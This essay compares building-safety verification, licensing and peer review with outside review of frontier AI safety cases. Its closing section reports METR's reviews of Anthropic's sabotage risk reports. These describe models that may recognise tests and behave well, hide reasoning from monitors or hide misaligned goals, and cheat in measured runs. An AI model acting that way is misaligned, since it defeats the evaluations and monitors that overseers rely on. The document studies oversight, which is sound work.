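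England's experience is evidence against letting verifiers compete for developers' business. Building developers there had reasons to prefer cheap, quick and undemanding inspectors, and AI developers would have the same reasons. An AI verifier would also have far fewer potential clients than a building inspector. If six developers were split evenly among three verifiers, a verifier that upset one client could lose half its income. The FRONTIER Act's rule that reports go straight to the government should help, because a developer could not withhold a bad report. Hackitt's solution would go further by having a public body assign the verifier.

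Money can create dependence even without competition. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the AI model access, worth about $400,000, that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. California's agency will have to consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. But the law lets the company pay the verifier at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

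None of these verifiers could refuse a model the way a building authority can refuse a design. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares what the 2026 proposals would let government do after a bad assessment. One federal proposal would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a release. Anthropic wants government to be able to block or deter a release, while OpenAI would give government only an advisory role.

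### Whether aviation's reasons apply to AI

Of these reasons, slow change applies least well to AI. An airliner design flies for decades, and engineers can learn from millions of flights before they alter it. Google's models became much better at hacking from one generation to the next, so the older models' record was a poor guide to what the new one could do.

AI companies care about their reputations, but a model's part in a cyberattack may never become known, whereas investigators can usually establish which aircraft crashed and why. Developers that release models every few months also face a definite loss if they delay a release, as Boeing would have if it had waited.

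The argument that only insiders know enough is partly true of AI. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell how Google used its model or how well its monitors worked. But a verifier with the access that the FRONTIER Act provides for could find that out without leaving the decision to Google's staff. Insiders also have less to offer in AI than in aviation, because even AI developers can't fully explain how their models work.

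A regulator could still copy what Congress did after the MAX crashes. It could approve named safety staff inside each developer, require them to report bad results and punish managers who pressure them. It would need enough people to supervise these staff. The FAA's 45 were too few for one manufacturer, and the EU AI Office has 36 for the whole industry. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not require a safety researcher who finds an AI equivalent of the ten-second test to tell anyone.

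## Licensing the engineers who write the safety argument

Under a 2003 law, an engineer who designs the beams and columns of a Scottish building can certify that the structure meets the regulations, and the local authority then makes no further check. Spinardi quotes an official guide that describes the certifiers as "experienced, competent and responsible professionals" whose employers have proper checking procedures.

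Scottish fire engineers have no such right, though many people in the field would like them to have it. The idea is attractive for authorities that can't follow a smoke simulation, because they would no longer have to judge each design. Instead, somebody would assess the engineer at the start of their career and from time to time after that.

### What a licence involves

American states have licensed engineers for more than a century. Candidates usually start with an accredited degree and an exam on the basics. They then work for about four years, normally under licensed engineers, and take a second exam in one branch of engineering. Those who pass are listed on a public register and may put their seal on drawings. They must follow a code of conduct that puts public safety ahead of the client's wishes, and a state board can revoke their license if they break it.

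In July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A late change to the steel rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on some connections, and nobody at the engineering firm had done the calculation that would have shown it. Missouri took away the licences of two engineers. One of them, Jack Gillum, had left the detailed work to a colleague but had put his seal on the drawings.

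A law can restrict a name or a type of work. "Architect" is a protected title in the UK, so only people on the register may use it, although anyone may design a house. Gas fitting is a reserved function, so an unregistered fitter who installs a gas boiler for money commits a crime, whatever job title they use.

A protected title helps clients who know to look for it, but they can still hire a cheaper, unlicensed "fire consultant". Reserving the function itself for licensed engineers prevents this, as long as the law clearly defines which work is reserved.

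### Why officials trust structural engineers

Officials in England and Wales may note whether a structural engineer has used the government's guidance, but according to Spinardi they don't normally question the calculations. They trust the engineer's training and experience, which the profession itself has assessed.

Structural engineers earned this trust partly because their failures are visible. A badly designed floor will sag or crack under everyday use, and the owner will complain. After major earthquakes, the Institution of Structural Engineers sends a funded team to find out how the buildings performed. When Spinardi wrote in 2016, fire engineers had no such team, and nobody had taken up proposals to create one.

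Developers told Meacham, in his study for the Scottish Government, that structural certification has many steps but seems to speed projects up. Some had waited nine months or more for an authority to approve a fire design.

### Where fire engineers need a licence

American engineers can take the second exam in fire protection, among other branches, and according to Spinardi, only licensed engineers can sign off designs in the US. Germany's states write their own building laws, drawing on a model code that requires anyone who prepares the fire safety case for a mid-sized building to have proved their knowledge of fire safety. Singapore's Civil Defence Force keeps a register of fire safety engineers, and a performance-based design must come from one of them.

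Anyone can practise as a fire engineer in the UK. Since 1996 the Institution of Fire Engineers has been able to register members who reach a professional standard, but the law doesn't require registration, so Spinardi calls it a weak guarantee of professional behaviour.

New Zealand protects the title "chartered professional engineer" but lets people without it practise engineering. The collapse of the CTV building in Christchurch, which killed 115 people in a 2011 earthquake, exposed one weakness of this voluntary system. The engineers' professional body was investigating Alan Reay, whose firm had designed the building, when he resigned his membership in 2014. It then dropped the complaint, and the High Court ruled in 2018 that it should have continued the investigation.

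| Country | Who may write a performance-based fire design | Who still checks it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A state-licensed engineer | The building authority, often in detail |
| Germany | Depends on the building; for mid-sized ones, someone with proven knowledge of fire safety | For larger and special buildings, the authority or a state-recognised checking engineer |
| Singapore | A registered fire safety engineer | A second registered engineer, then the Civil Defence Force |
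| UK | Anyone | The building authority or, in England, sometimes a private firm |
| New Zealand | Anyone, though councils often look for a chartered engineer | The council |

In Scotland, a structural certificate can replace the regulator's detailed check of a design. None of these countries treats a fire engineer's licence that way. Spinardi finds that regulators scrutinise fire designs in detail even in the US, where licensing is strongest.

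He suggests this is because fire engineering differs from structural engineering, especially in how rarely its mistakes come to light. That may be part of the reason, but many American building departments review structural calculations too. An official who has a legal duty to approve a building may not want to do so without reading the engineer's work.

A licence also can't settle the questions a reviewer most needs to ask, such as whether a medium fire growth rate suits the contents of a particular hall. It shows only that the engineer once demonstrated a general grasp of how fires grow. American authorities seem to use licences to decide whose designs are worth reading. This spares them some of the worst submissions, but they still need the same expertise to review the rest.

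### The fire engineers at Grenfell

The client for the Grenfell Tower refurbishment appointed the fire engineering consultancy Exova in 2012, five years before the fire, according to Construction Management's *Grenfell*, a trade press report on the public inquiry. Exova wrote one fire safety strategy for the existing tower and another for the refurbishment.

The inquiry heard that a senior engineer at Exova reviewed the firm's report on the existing Grenfell Tower and signed it off as "fine" despite its omissions, assumptions and gaps (Inside Housing, *Fire engineer signed off Grenfell assessment as “fine”*).

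The strategy for the refurbishment had a more serious gap. Exova wrote that the changes would not help fire spread up the outside of the building, and promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version. It never produced that version. Rydon, which became the main contractor in 2014, did not keep Exova on, though Exova continued to give some advice.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not accept Exova's reduced role as an excuse. In passages quoted by the trade magazine Building, it found that Exova should have identified the proposed cladding and seen that it was combustible. It called the failure "not only inadequate but positively dangerous". The firm's involvement had also given the client and the design team "a false sense of security", because some of them believed somebody had dealt with fire safety properly.

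Licensing engineers might have helped in two ways. A named engineer would have had to answer personally for the missing analysis. And if the law had allowed only registered engineers to write the fire strategy, Rydon could not have gone ahead without one to finish it.

But the project's architects did have a protected title. The inquiry found that their firm, Studio E, bore a very significant degree of responsibility for the disaster. Training and registration had not ensured that they understood the fire risks of cladding a tower. If clients trust licensed fire engineers more than they trusted Exova, poor work by a licensed engineer could give them an even stronger false sense of security.

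### A regulated profession by 2029

In September 2024 the inquiry recommended that the law recognise and protect the profession of fire engineer, and that an independent body set standards, keep a register and regulate conduct. It also recommended that a registered fire engineer write the fire safety strategy that goes to the regulator with plans for a higher-risk building, such as a tall block of flats.

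The government accepted this and set up a panel to define what a competent fire engineer should know. In its Authoritative Statement of December 2025, the Fire Engineers Advisory Panel (2025) described a profession with no single recognised route into it and no consistent ethical standards. Confidence in fire engineers was poor, and there were too few of them.

The panel wants the law to protect both the title and the function. The reserved function would be writing the fire safety strategy. The panel says the strategy should include a technical demonstration of how the building will perform in a fire, with its assumptions and uncertainties. It should also explain how the different safety systems depend on one another, how vulnerable people will be kept safe and what needs regular maintenance. The fire engineer would review it periodically for as long as the building is in use. The strategy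 would be much like the safety case that Buhl and colleagues want from AI developers, except that the law would restrict who may write it.

Entry would normally require an accredited degree, followed by a period of work under a regulated fire engineer and a review by the regulator. The panel would accept an apprenticeship that reached the same standard. The panel also says fire engineers who work for regulators should meet standards comparable to those for designers.

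That last proposal would do most to reduce expertise asymmetry but could be the hardest to carry out. Academics told Meacham that all fire engineering graduates went to consulting firms, many of them abroad, and none to Scottish building authorities or the fire service. If the law requires developers to use registered engineers, private firms will want even more of them.

On the day the panel reported, the UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) promised to legislate on both the title and the function of fire engineers. Practising engineers will have to prove their competence, whatever their experience. The government has not decided who will regulate them. The inquiry asked for an independent body, but ministers are also considering whether an existing regulator or professional body could do this.

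By September 2026 the UK government had set up a Transitional Board to work on standards and routes to registration, and was offering universities £13 million to train more fire engineers, according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). In the same report, the government acknowledged that applications for higher-risk buildings do not have to include a fire safety strategy, correcting its earlier statement that they already did.

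Most of the work is still to come. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) schedules a public consultation for the last three months of 2026 and a bill for between 2027 and 2029. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) gives 31 December 2029 as the target for a regulated profession, more than twelve years after the fire. The rule that a registered engineer must write the strategy could take longer, because it depends on having enough registered engineers.

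### Spinardi's two objections

Spinardi doubted in 2016 that fire engineering was mature enough to regulate itself. Some of its newer members had doctorates but little experience, while the older ones had decades of experience, much of it applying prescriptive rules. People with these different backgrounds may not agree on what competence means when they assess one another. Courts also need an agreed standard, because they judge professionals against ordinarily competent colleagues.

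Scottish building officials told Meacham that some fire engineers had "too much of a 'can do' attitude" and would take on anything to do with fire, whether or not they were qualified. Licensing may not solve this problem, because licensed engineers usually decide for themselves which jobs they are competent to do.

Supporters of licensing can reply that professions mature partly because the law forces them to. Universities have more reason to run a course if graduates need it to practise. The panel also points to a syllabus that David Rasbash proposed in 1980, which fire engineers could build on. Ben Bradford, whom Spinardi quotes as saying that the profession was "in its infancy", now sits on the Transitional Board helping to design its regulation. This is a good argument for starting to license engineers, but it doesn't justify leaving the work of the first licence holders unchecked.

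Spinardi's other objection is harder to answer. Serious fires are so rare that most bad designs are never exposed, so the profession can't learn from them and a licensing body can't strike off the engineers responsible.

An engineer can sign many dangerous designs and retire before a fire reveals any of the flaws. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that an engineer signs 20 designs a year for 30 years, and 5% of them have a dangerous flaw. That makes 30 flawed buildings, which have been in use for an average of 15 years when the engineer retires. If each building has a one in 5,000 chance per year of a fire that would reveal its flaw, the chance that any flaw comes to light during the engineer's career is about 9%.

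The licensing body doesn't have to wait for fires, though. If it had an expert review 20 of the engineer's designs, picked at random, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them was flawed. It could also pay a team to investigate fires, as structural engineers do after earthquakes. Engineers would then learn from small fires and near misses, even when nobody was hurt.

Random audits probably meet most of this objection, but only if the auditors can recognise a dangerous flaw. The licensing body would need some of the scarce experts whom building authorities have failed to hire. It would need fewer than those authorities do, because it would check only a sample and could serve the whole country.

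### Who would hold an AI licence

Most proposals for AI licensing would license organisations. In September 2023, for example, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing the most advanced models be required to get a licence from a new oversight body. The FRONTIER Act's licences for verifiers are a more recent example.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should write technical standards and police its own members. She hopes this would give engineers more power over design decisions that companies now control. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched a qualification in AI auditing in 2025, but it is voluntary.

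The American attempt to license software engineers is discouraging. The state boards offered a licensing exam from 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few software engineers had a reason to take it, because most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The same exemption lets an engineer help design a Boeing airliner without a licence. An AI licence with this exemption would cover almost nobody at a frontier developer.

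Sharma's proposal, by contrast, would cover too many people, most of whom never work on anything that could cause a catastrophe. A regulator worried about safety cases could start with the few people who sign them. Signing a safety case for a frontier model would be reserved for licensed engineers, and other staff could work as before.

No signatory could personally vouch for everything in an AI safety case, which has to cover the access controls, the monitors and the people who assign the work as well as the model. The British panel faced a similar problem, because a fire strategy draws on the work of architects, structural engineers and others. It decided that each profession should answer for its own part and the fire engineer for how the parts fit together. The signatory of an AI safety case could divide responsibility in the same way with specialists in testing, security and monitoring.

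A licensing law would have to exempt critics. In 2017 Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights and called himself an engineer. He had a degree in electronics but no licence. He won in federal court the following year. Some critics of DeepMind's safety case had never worked on a safety case before, and a badly drafted law could have stopped them from criticising it.

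### What an AI licensing exam could test

An examiner could already set reasonable questions on some of the skills needed to write a safety argument. Candidates could work out what they can infer about a model's true success rate from 50 failed attempts, find the missing step in an argument, or explain why eleven similar tests provide less evidence than eleven different ones. These skills would have improved the safety cases companies have published so far.

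The examiner would struggle with the most important questions, such as how to tell whether a model failed a test on purpose, because nobody has reliable answers yet. Fire engineers disagree about inputs and margins, but they have decades of experiments to draw on. Spinardi's first objection is therefore much stronger for AI than for fire. For now, an AI licence could show only that someone reasons carefully and knows the common mistakes, but most people would take it to mean more.

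The first licence holders would also have nobody qualified to supervise them. Most people with relevant experience work for the developers or used to, so current and former developer staff would probably set the standard and assess one another against it.

The second objection applies more strongly to some claims than to others. AI developers find out about many ordinary mistakes within weeks, because millions of people use their models and some of them try to get past the safeguards. A licensing body could learn from those failures and ask who had signed the relevant safety case. But a claim that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in ten million is even harder to check against experience than a fire design, so an engineer could be badly wrong about it for a whole career without anyone finding out.

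### Whether a signatory could refuse

In January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president in Utah signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

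A reserved function would have made that harder, because the company would have needed another licensed person willing to risk their own licence. But a developer with several licensed employees could still keep asking until one agreed. To prevent this, the law would have to require anyone who refused to sign to tell the regulator, and require the next person asked to explain why they disagreed.

AI safety staff may find it harder to refuse than structural engineers do. A consulting engineer who loses one client usually has others, whereas an AI company's employee has only one employer and often owns a large stake in it. In 2024 Anthropic put Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in charge of overseeing its safety policy. A founder has more power to stop a release than a junior researcher, but also much more money at stake. But AI experts are in such demand that someone who resigned over a safety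 case could probably find another job quickly.

The Grenfell inquiry wanted managers to share responsibility with engineers. It recommended that a senior manager of the firm leading the design sign a statement that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make a higher-risk building safe. The UK government is still considering how to do this and has paused work on a voluntary scheme. An AI law could likewise require two signatures, one from the licensed engineer and one from an executive who has read any refusals.

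A regulator would benefit from knowing that a licensed engineer had refused to sign a safety case, even if it could not follow the technical dispute behind the refusal. A small team like the EU AI Office's could use such refusals to decide which safety case to read first and whom to call.

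## Independent peer review of fire engineering designs

The building departments of New York and Los Angeles employ their own engineers and receive designs from licensed engineers. Meacham's study for the Scottish Government found that big-city departments like these still often require an outside review of an engineered design. Smaller American departments rarely have engineers on staff, so they reject the design, look for an outside reviewer or trust the designer's qualifications.

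Peer review is a check by a qualified engineer who did not work on the design. It gives an authority access to expertise for a single building without having to hire a permanent expert. The authority then has to decide how far to trust the reviewer.

### What a peer reviewer does

The Society of Fire Protection Engineers (SFPE) publishes a guide to starting, scoping, conducting and reporting a peer review. The 2020 edition is free, and Jelenewicz (2020) encouraged engineers to pass it on to building authorities.

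*Practice Note 2* (2018), from Engineering New Zealand, the country's main professional body for engineers, describes peer review step by step. The client and the reviewer first agree on a written brief that states what the designer had to achieve, which parts of the design the reviewer will examine, which documents might be hard to get and who will receive the result. The reviewer should have at least as much expertise as the designer and no financial interest in the outcome.

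The reviewer then studies the design and sends the designer questions, keeping one log of every document received and another of every question and answer. If the two engineers can't agree on something important, the reviewer gives the client a summary of the dispute. In the final report, the reviewer states what they did and didn't examine, what information they took on trust, what needs more investigation and who may rely on the report. For a building that needs council approval, the reviewer also signs a statement that, in their opinion, the design will comply with the building code.

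Reviewers are there to find problems, and Engineering New Zealand tells those who check a design against the code not to propose "better" solutions. It also tells them not to comment on the designer's general competence, although a council might want to know about it.

### Reading, checking and repeating

A reviewer who only reads the report can notice a missing fire scenario or inconsistent numbers. Checking the method requires a specialist who can judge the choice of design fire and software. A reviewer can also repeat the analysis by rerunning the designer's input file or building a separate model.

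Rerunning the file shows whether the printed results came from it, but any mistake in the file will produce the same wrong answer. To find a mistake like the missing ampersand in the Lund University exercise, another engineer would have to read the input file closely, or build a new model and ask why its results differed.

Under most guidance, reviewers are expected to check only the method. Engineering New Zealand leaves detailed checks of calculations to the designer's own firm unless the client asks for them. IIBEC's *Peer Review Effective Efficient and Educational* quotes an American public works manual that takes the same approach, except that the reviewer must verify that someone else did the checks and documented them.

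Some authorities ask for more. The American military's fire protection criteria, *UFC 3-600-01*, forbid designers to leave out critical data and entitle reviewers to any technical references they request. The peer review chapter of the Singapore Civil Defence Force's *Singapore Fire Safety Engineering Guidelines 2025* includes a section on modelling for sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes, as one of the Helsingborg reviewers wanted the designer to do.

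### The Aneha scandal

In November 2005, Japan's construction ministry announced that Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who did structural calculations for other firms, had been falsifying them. Investigators eventually found about 100 affected buildings, mostly blocks of flats and hotels. Some were so weak that they might have collapsed in a strong earthquake, and residents had to move out.

Aneha ran government-approved software with earthquake forces that were too low, then combined pages from that run with pages from a run that used the correct forces. The result looked like one complete calculation for a safe building. Private inspection firms and local governments approved his designs after reading the printouts without repeating the calculation. Repeating it would have shown that the designs failed.

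A court sentenced Aneha to five years in prison. From June 2007, Japan required larger buildings, such as concrete ones more than 20 metres tall, to pass a second check on top of the ordinary approval. Structural specialists working for the prefecture or a body it appointed had to review the calculation. If the designer had used approved software, the reviewers could rerun the calculation from the designer's data.

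Japan had too few specialists ready, and approvals slowed badly. In September 2007 builders started more than 40% fewer homes than a year earlier. Aneha falsified structural calculations. A fire simulation involves more judgement than those do, so rerunning one would be less conclusive. But a reviewer who receives only a printed fire report is just as exposed to fraud as the Japanese checkers were.

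### Massachusetts

A local building official in Massachusetts can't approve an engineered fire design. The state code as of 2018, quoted in Meacham's study for the Scottish Government, requires the owner to hire an independent registered design professional to review the design. The reviewer examines the assumptions, methods and resulting fire protection, and decides whether they fit the aims of the code and accepted engineering practice.

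The reviewer then writes to the building official, listing every departure from the prescriptive rules and describing how the design complies in some other way. If the reviewer agrees with the design, the owner attaches the review to an application asking the State Building Code Appeals Board for permission to depart from the rules. The official normally can't issue a permit until the board agrees.

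This spares the official from judging the smoke simulation. The board hears cases from the whole state, so its members should see far more engineered designs than any one town does. But the owner chooses the reviewer, and the passage Meacham quotes doesn't say what happens if the reviewer objects. An owner could presumably look for a more agreeable reviewer. The rule that reviewers report to the building official makes this harder to hide, as long as the first reviewer writes a report.

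Meacham thinks the process "seems to run smoothly" because the state regulates it well. His firm is based in Massachusetts, so he is well placed to know, but he gives no figures for how many dangerous designs the reviewers have stopped.

### Singapore

Singapore gives more people a part in the process. SCDF's *Performance Based Plan Approval Process* sets out these steps:

1. The building owner hires a registered fire safety engineer, who writes a brief describing the proposed approach, methods and software.
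2. SCDF agrees to the brief, agrees with conditions or rejects it.
3. The engineer writes a full report and a manual for whoever will run the building. The manual explains what the analysis assumed, such as a limit on how much combustible material the building may contain.
4. The owner hires a peer reviewer, who must also be a registered fire safety engineer, to assess these documents and write a report.
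5. The architect or engineer responsible for the project submits everything to SCDF, which may select it for an audit.
6. After construction, the owner hires a registered inspector, who must be a fire safety engineer too, to inspect the work.

SCDF agrees to the method before the engineer has final results, which makes it harder for the engineer to choose a test that the building is sure to pass. The inspector also protects against a builder who quietly leaves something out, which a review of the drawings could not reveal.

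According to SCDF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the peer reviewer must not be involved until the design documents are finished. Engineering New Zealand recommends involving the reviewer early on large projects, so that they can find a basic flaw before it becomes expensive to fix. A reviewer who starts late will also be under pressure not to reopen the whole design. However, one who starts early may end up checking their own advice. Singapore partly avoids the choice by having SCDF look at the brief early and the peer reviewer look at the finished design.

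If the reviewer objects, SCDF expects the two engineers to discuss the matter objectively and resolve it. That may be difficult in such a small profession. The figures in SCDF's *Fire Safety Engineer (FSE) Workshop* (2022) add up to 95 registrations since 2004, only 14 of them after 2010. Some of those engineers must have stopped practising.

At a meeting described in SCDF's *Fire Safety Engineers (FSE) Workshop* (2022), Singapore's officials then said they would require peer reviewers to have ten years' experience, so that novices would not review veterans' work. Ten of the 12 engineers who responded to the proposal supported it. If SCDF counts the ten years from registration, the rule excluded few people at first, because only nine of the 95 engineers had registered after 2012. But an engineer who registered in 2022 would have to wait until 2032 to review anyone's work.

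### Germany's checking engineers

In Germany, a private fire expert writes a fire safety concept for most buildings over 7 metres tall. A publicly appointed checking engineer then examines it, usually for the building authority but in some states for the owner. According to Meacham's study for the Scottish Government, a chamber of engineers or a similar body appoints these engineers and publishes their names. They generally need a degree, about five years' experience and proof of their knowledge.

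Checking engineers can also visit the site and confirm to the authority that the builder followed the plans. Other specialists test equipment such as alarms and smoke extraction before certain buildings open, and generally every three years after that.

Many German states set the checkers' fees by regulation. This removes the price competition that Hackitt's panel criticised in England.

Meacham believed that so many layers of checking could give a high degree of confidence, but that they take a lot of time, money and experts. He didn't think Scotland had enough fire engineers to copy either Germany or Singapore.

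### New Zealand

New Zealand uses peer review widely but has had much less control over it. Engineers, councils and the fire service told Meacham that unqualified people, who can practise there legally, were damaging the review process. Some of these people worked for both councils and designers.

Even good engineers could find it hard to be independent. James Firestone, a fire service engineer interviewed in Bishop's *The sharp edge*, explained that councils used to employ their own engineers but now mostly hired private firms, so a firm might act for an applicant one week and check another applicant's design for a council the next. Engineers who take turns reviewing each other have an obvious reason to be lenient. Firestone still thought the system worked adequately overall, and said that substandard buildings had become rare.

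He was also concerned that councils often passed the fire service's advice straight to the private reviewer, who might then negotiate a solution with the applicant. The fire service had no chance to comment on the result.

Some of the best-documented failures of peer review involve structural engineers. Engineering New Zealand's *Quality Issues in the Building System* describes an eight-storey steel building at 230 High Street in Christchurch. The design engineer hired two peer reviewers, who found several problems he needed to fix but signed their statements anyway. He didn't fix everything, and the council relied on the signatures when it approved the design.

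In November 2017, during construction, an engineer from another firm noticed faults visible from the street. An expert later identified 13 concerns, and the design did not meet the relevant standard on ten of them. The reviewers had found problems before construction began but did not contact the council about them until June 2018.

In Masterton, the head of an engineering firm signed off five commercial buildings without knowing how thoroughly his staff had checked them. The council hired a reviewer to screen the designs quickly, then approved four of them. The sign-off and the screening each seem to have made the other look less necessary, and partly because the screening was reassuring, nobody carried out a full peer review. Later investigations found that the buildings did not meet the standards.

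These cases show that a signed review can be very weak evidence that a design is sound. Engineering New Zealand chose them because they went wrong, so they don't show how often review fails.

### What makes a review useful

The table compares the four systems.

| | Massachusetts | Singapore | Germany | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can review | A registered design professional | A registered fire safety engineer | An engineer appointed by a public body | Anyone the council accepts |
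| Who hires the reviewer | The owner | The owner | The authority or the owner, depending on the state | The applicant's side or the council |
| What the state does itself | An appeals board decides every case | SCDF agrees to the brief and audits some designs | Public bodies choose who may review | Councils decide, mostly without engineers of their own |

A useful review depends first on having enough qualified people. Singapore and Massachusetts limit the work to registered professionals, which keeps out the worst reviewers. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) reported what it called anecdotal evidence that, in many designers' experience, unlicensed people often did haphazard reviews, while reviews required by law were mostly professional. Registration doesn't help much when engineers review each other's work, though, because even excellent engineers on a short list may depend on one another's goodwill.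 An authority could bar two engineers from reviewing each other within a few years, or hire reviewers from abroad, as Engineering New Zealand suggests when the country lacks the expertise.

Who appoints the reviewer probably matters more than who pays. The International Code Council's *Performance Based Design Shouldn't Need to be a Gamble* describes one of the council's model codes, under which the owner hires the reviewer but the building official has to approve the choice. In Utah, Unified Fire Authority's *Peer Review for Fire Protection Systems* lists approved reviewers and bars them from checking their own firms' plans. Both arrangements exclude unsuitable reviewers, but an owner can still pick the most lenient of the rest.

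From 2005, the New Zealand Fire Service's Design Review Unit checked certain designs and charged councils for its hours, without making a profit. The councils passed the charge on to applicants. Applicants therefore paid for the review but could not choose the reviewer or take their next job to another one.

Audits of the same unit provide some of the only measured evidence on whether reviewers need better access to a design. *The Building Act 2004 and the New Zealand Fire Service* (Merry and Spearpoint, 2008) reports on two audits that the fire service commissioned in 2006, each covering about 25 projects. The auditors thought the unit's assessment was appropriate in 80% of cases where the designer had supplied enough information, but in only 47% of cases where the designer hadn't.

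The samples were small, and designers who sent too little information may also have produced designs that were harder to assess. The auditors judged the quality of the reviews, but nobody measured whether the reviews made the buildings safer. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an authority should refuse to start a review until it has the input files, the sources for the main assumptions and an adequate description of the method. Even when designers sent good information, the auditors disagreed with one assessment in five.

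Detailed review also had drawbacks. Most of the 17 consultants who answered a survey were doing less performance-based design than before the unit existed, and they blamed delay, expense and uncertainty. Fourteen of the 17 did not find the unit's advice useful. The consultants had an interest in lighter review, but the auditors had made one of the same criticisms, that the unit failed to consider buildings as a whole. After a later change in the law, councils only had to consult the fire service, and its detailed reviews stopped being routine.

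The reviewer also has to answer to someone who wants to know about a design's problems. At 230 High Street, the reviewers worked for the designer whose mistakes they had found. If every review had to go to the authority and the client at the same time, the council would have received the reviewers' list of problems.

Finally, peer review needs a procedure for disagreements between the reviewer and the designer, because without one the easiest way to end them is for the reviewer to give in. An authority could refuse to accept a signature while any serious question remains open, and send the dispute to a third engineer or a state board.

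Support for these conditions comes mostly from the opinions of experienced people and close investigations of a few failures. Serious fires are too rare for anyone to compare the protection that reviewed and unreviewed buildings give people.

### Whether a regulator can judge the review

A council that can't follow a smoke simulation can often still check whether somebody reviewed it properly. An official can check that the reviewer was independent, that the review covered the parts of the design that matter, and that the designer answered every question in the log. At 230 High Street, nobody needed to understand steel to ask why the reviewers had signed while problems were unresolved. A small AI regulator could ask the same kind of question about a safety case.

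A review that found nothing is much harder to judge, because the design may be excellent or the reviewer may have skimmed it. Engineering New Zealand says that councils can tell how rigorous a signed review was only from the log.

An authority could estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by occasionally paying for two separate reviews of the same design. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four of the flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If they also found about 40% of all the flaws, the design has about 20 (8 ÷ 0.4). Together the reviewers found 14, so about six remain. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many faults their inspections missed.

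The estimate will be too low if both reviewers had the same training and overlook the same things. Someone also has to decide which comments describe real flaws. But the overlap is informative even without an exact estimate. The nine Helsingborg reviewers overlapped so little on the sharpest points that any one alone would probably have missed a lot.

An authority could also test reviewers directly, by having an expert plant mistakes in an old design and asking everyone on the approved list to review it. The authority would need the expert only occasionally, so a state or national regulator could afford this even if a town could not. The test would show which reviewers can find the mistakes the expert thought of, though reviewers who know it is a test will probably look harder than usual.

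## Independent review of AI developers' safety claims

When a building authority asks for a peer review, it usually has to decide whether to approve a design. Outside experts have begun to review frontier AI developers' safety arguments in a similar way, but mostly at the companies' invitation, and no official has to approve or refuse anything based on their findings.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are similar to safety cases and argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR saw a good deal of private material, whereas the review of DeepMind's scheming argument relied mostly on published text.

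| Published | Subject of the review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one formal staff interview | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
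| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | The report and a private supplement | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| 20 October 2026 | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | The internal report only | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by newer models | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

### What METR found by asking

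METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. A small team received Anthropic's draft report on 20 August and could question staff in a shared chat channel. The team also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one such interview by publication.

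The checklist still turned up a mistake in what Anthropic had told METR about training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour, which would make the monitors less useful. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this by reading the draft more carefully, because Anthropic had not known.

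An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. It could not verify some of what Anthropic told it, including estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR disagreed mainly about tests of the model's behaviour, because it thought Opus 4 might recognise a test and behave well without writing that it had noticed. The same doubt was central to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, and METR marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". METR had some evidence of its own from measuring what the models could do. It had found 19 runs in which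 Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

Anthropic changed its report after METR's first draft, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable of covert misbehaviour than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

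### A survey of 16 employees

Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do research by itself had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model could not do so mainly by surveying 16 staff, whom it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

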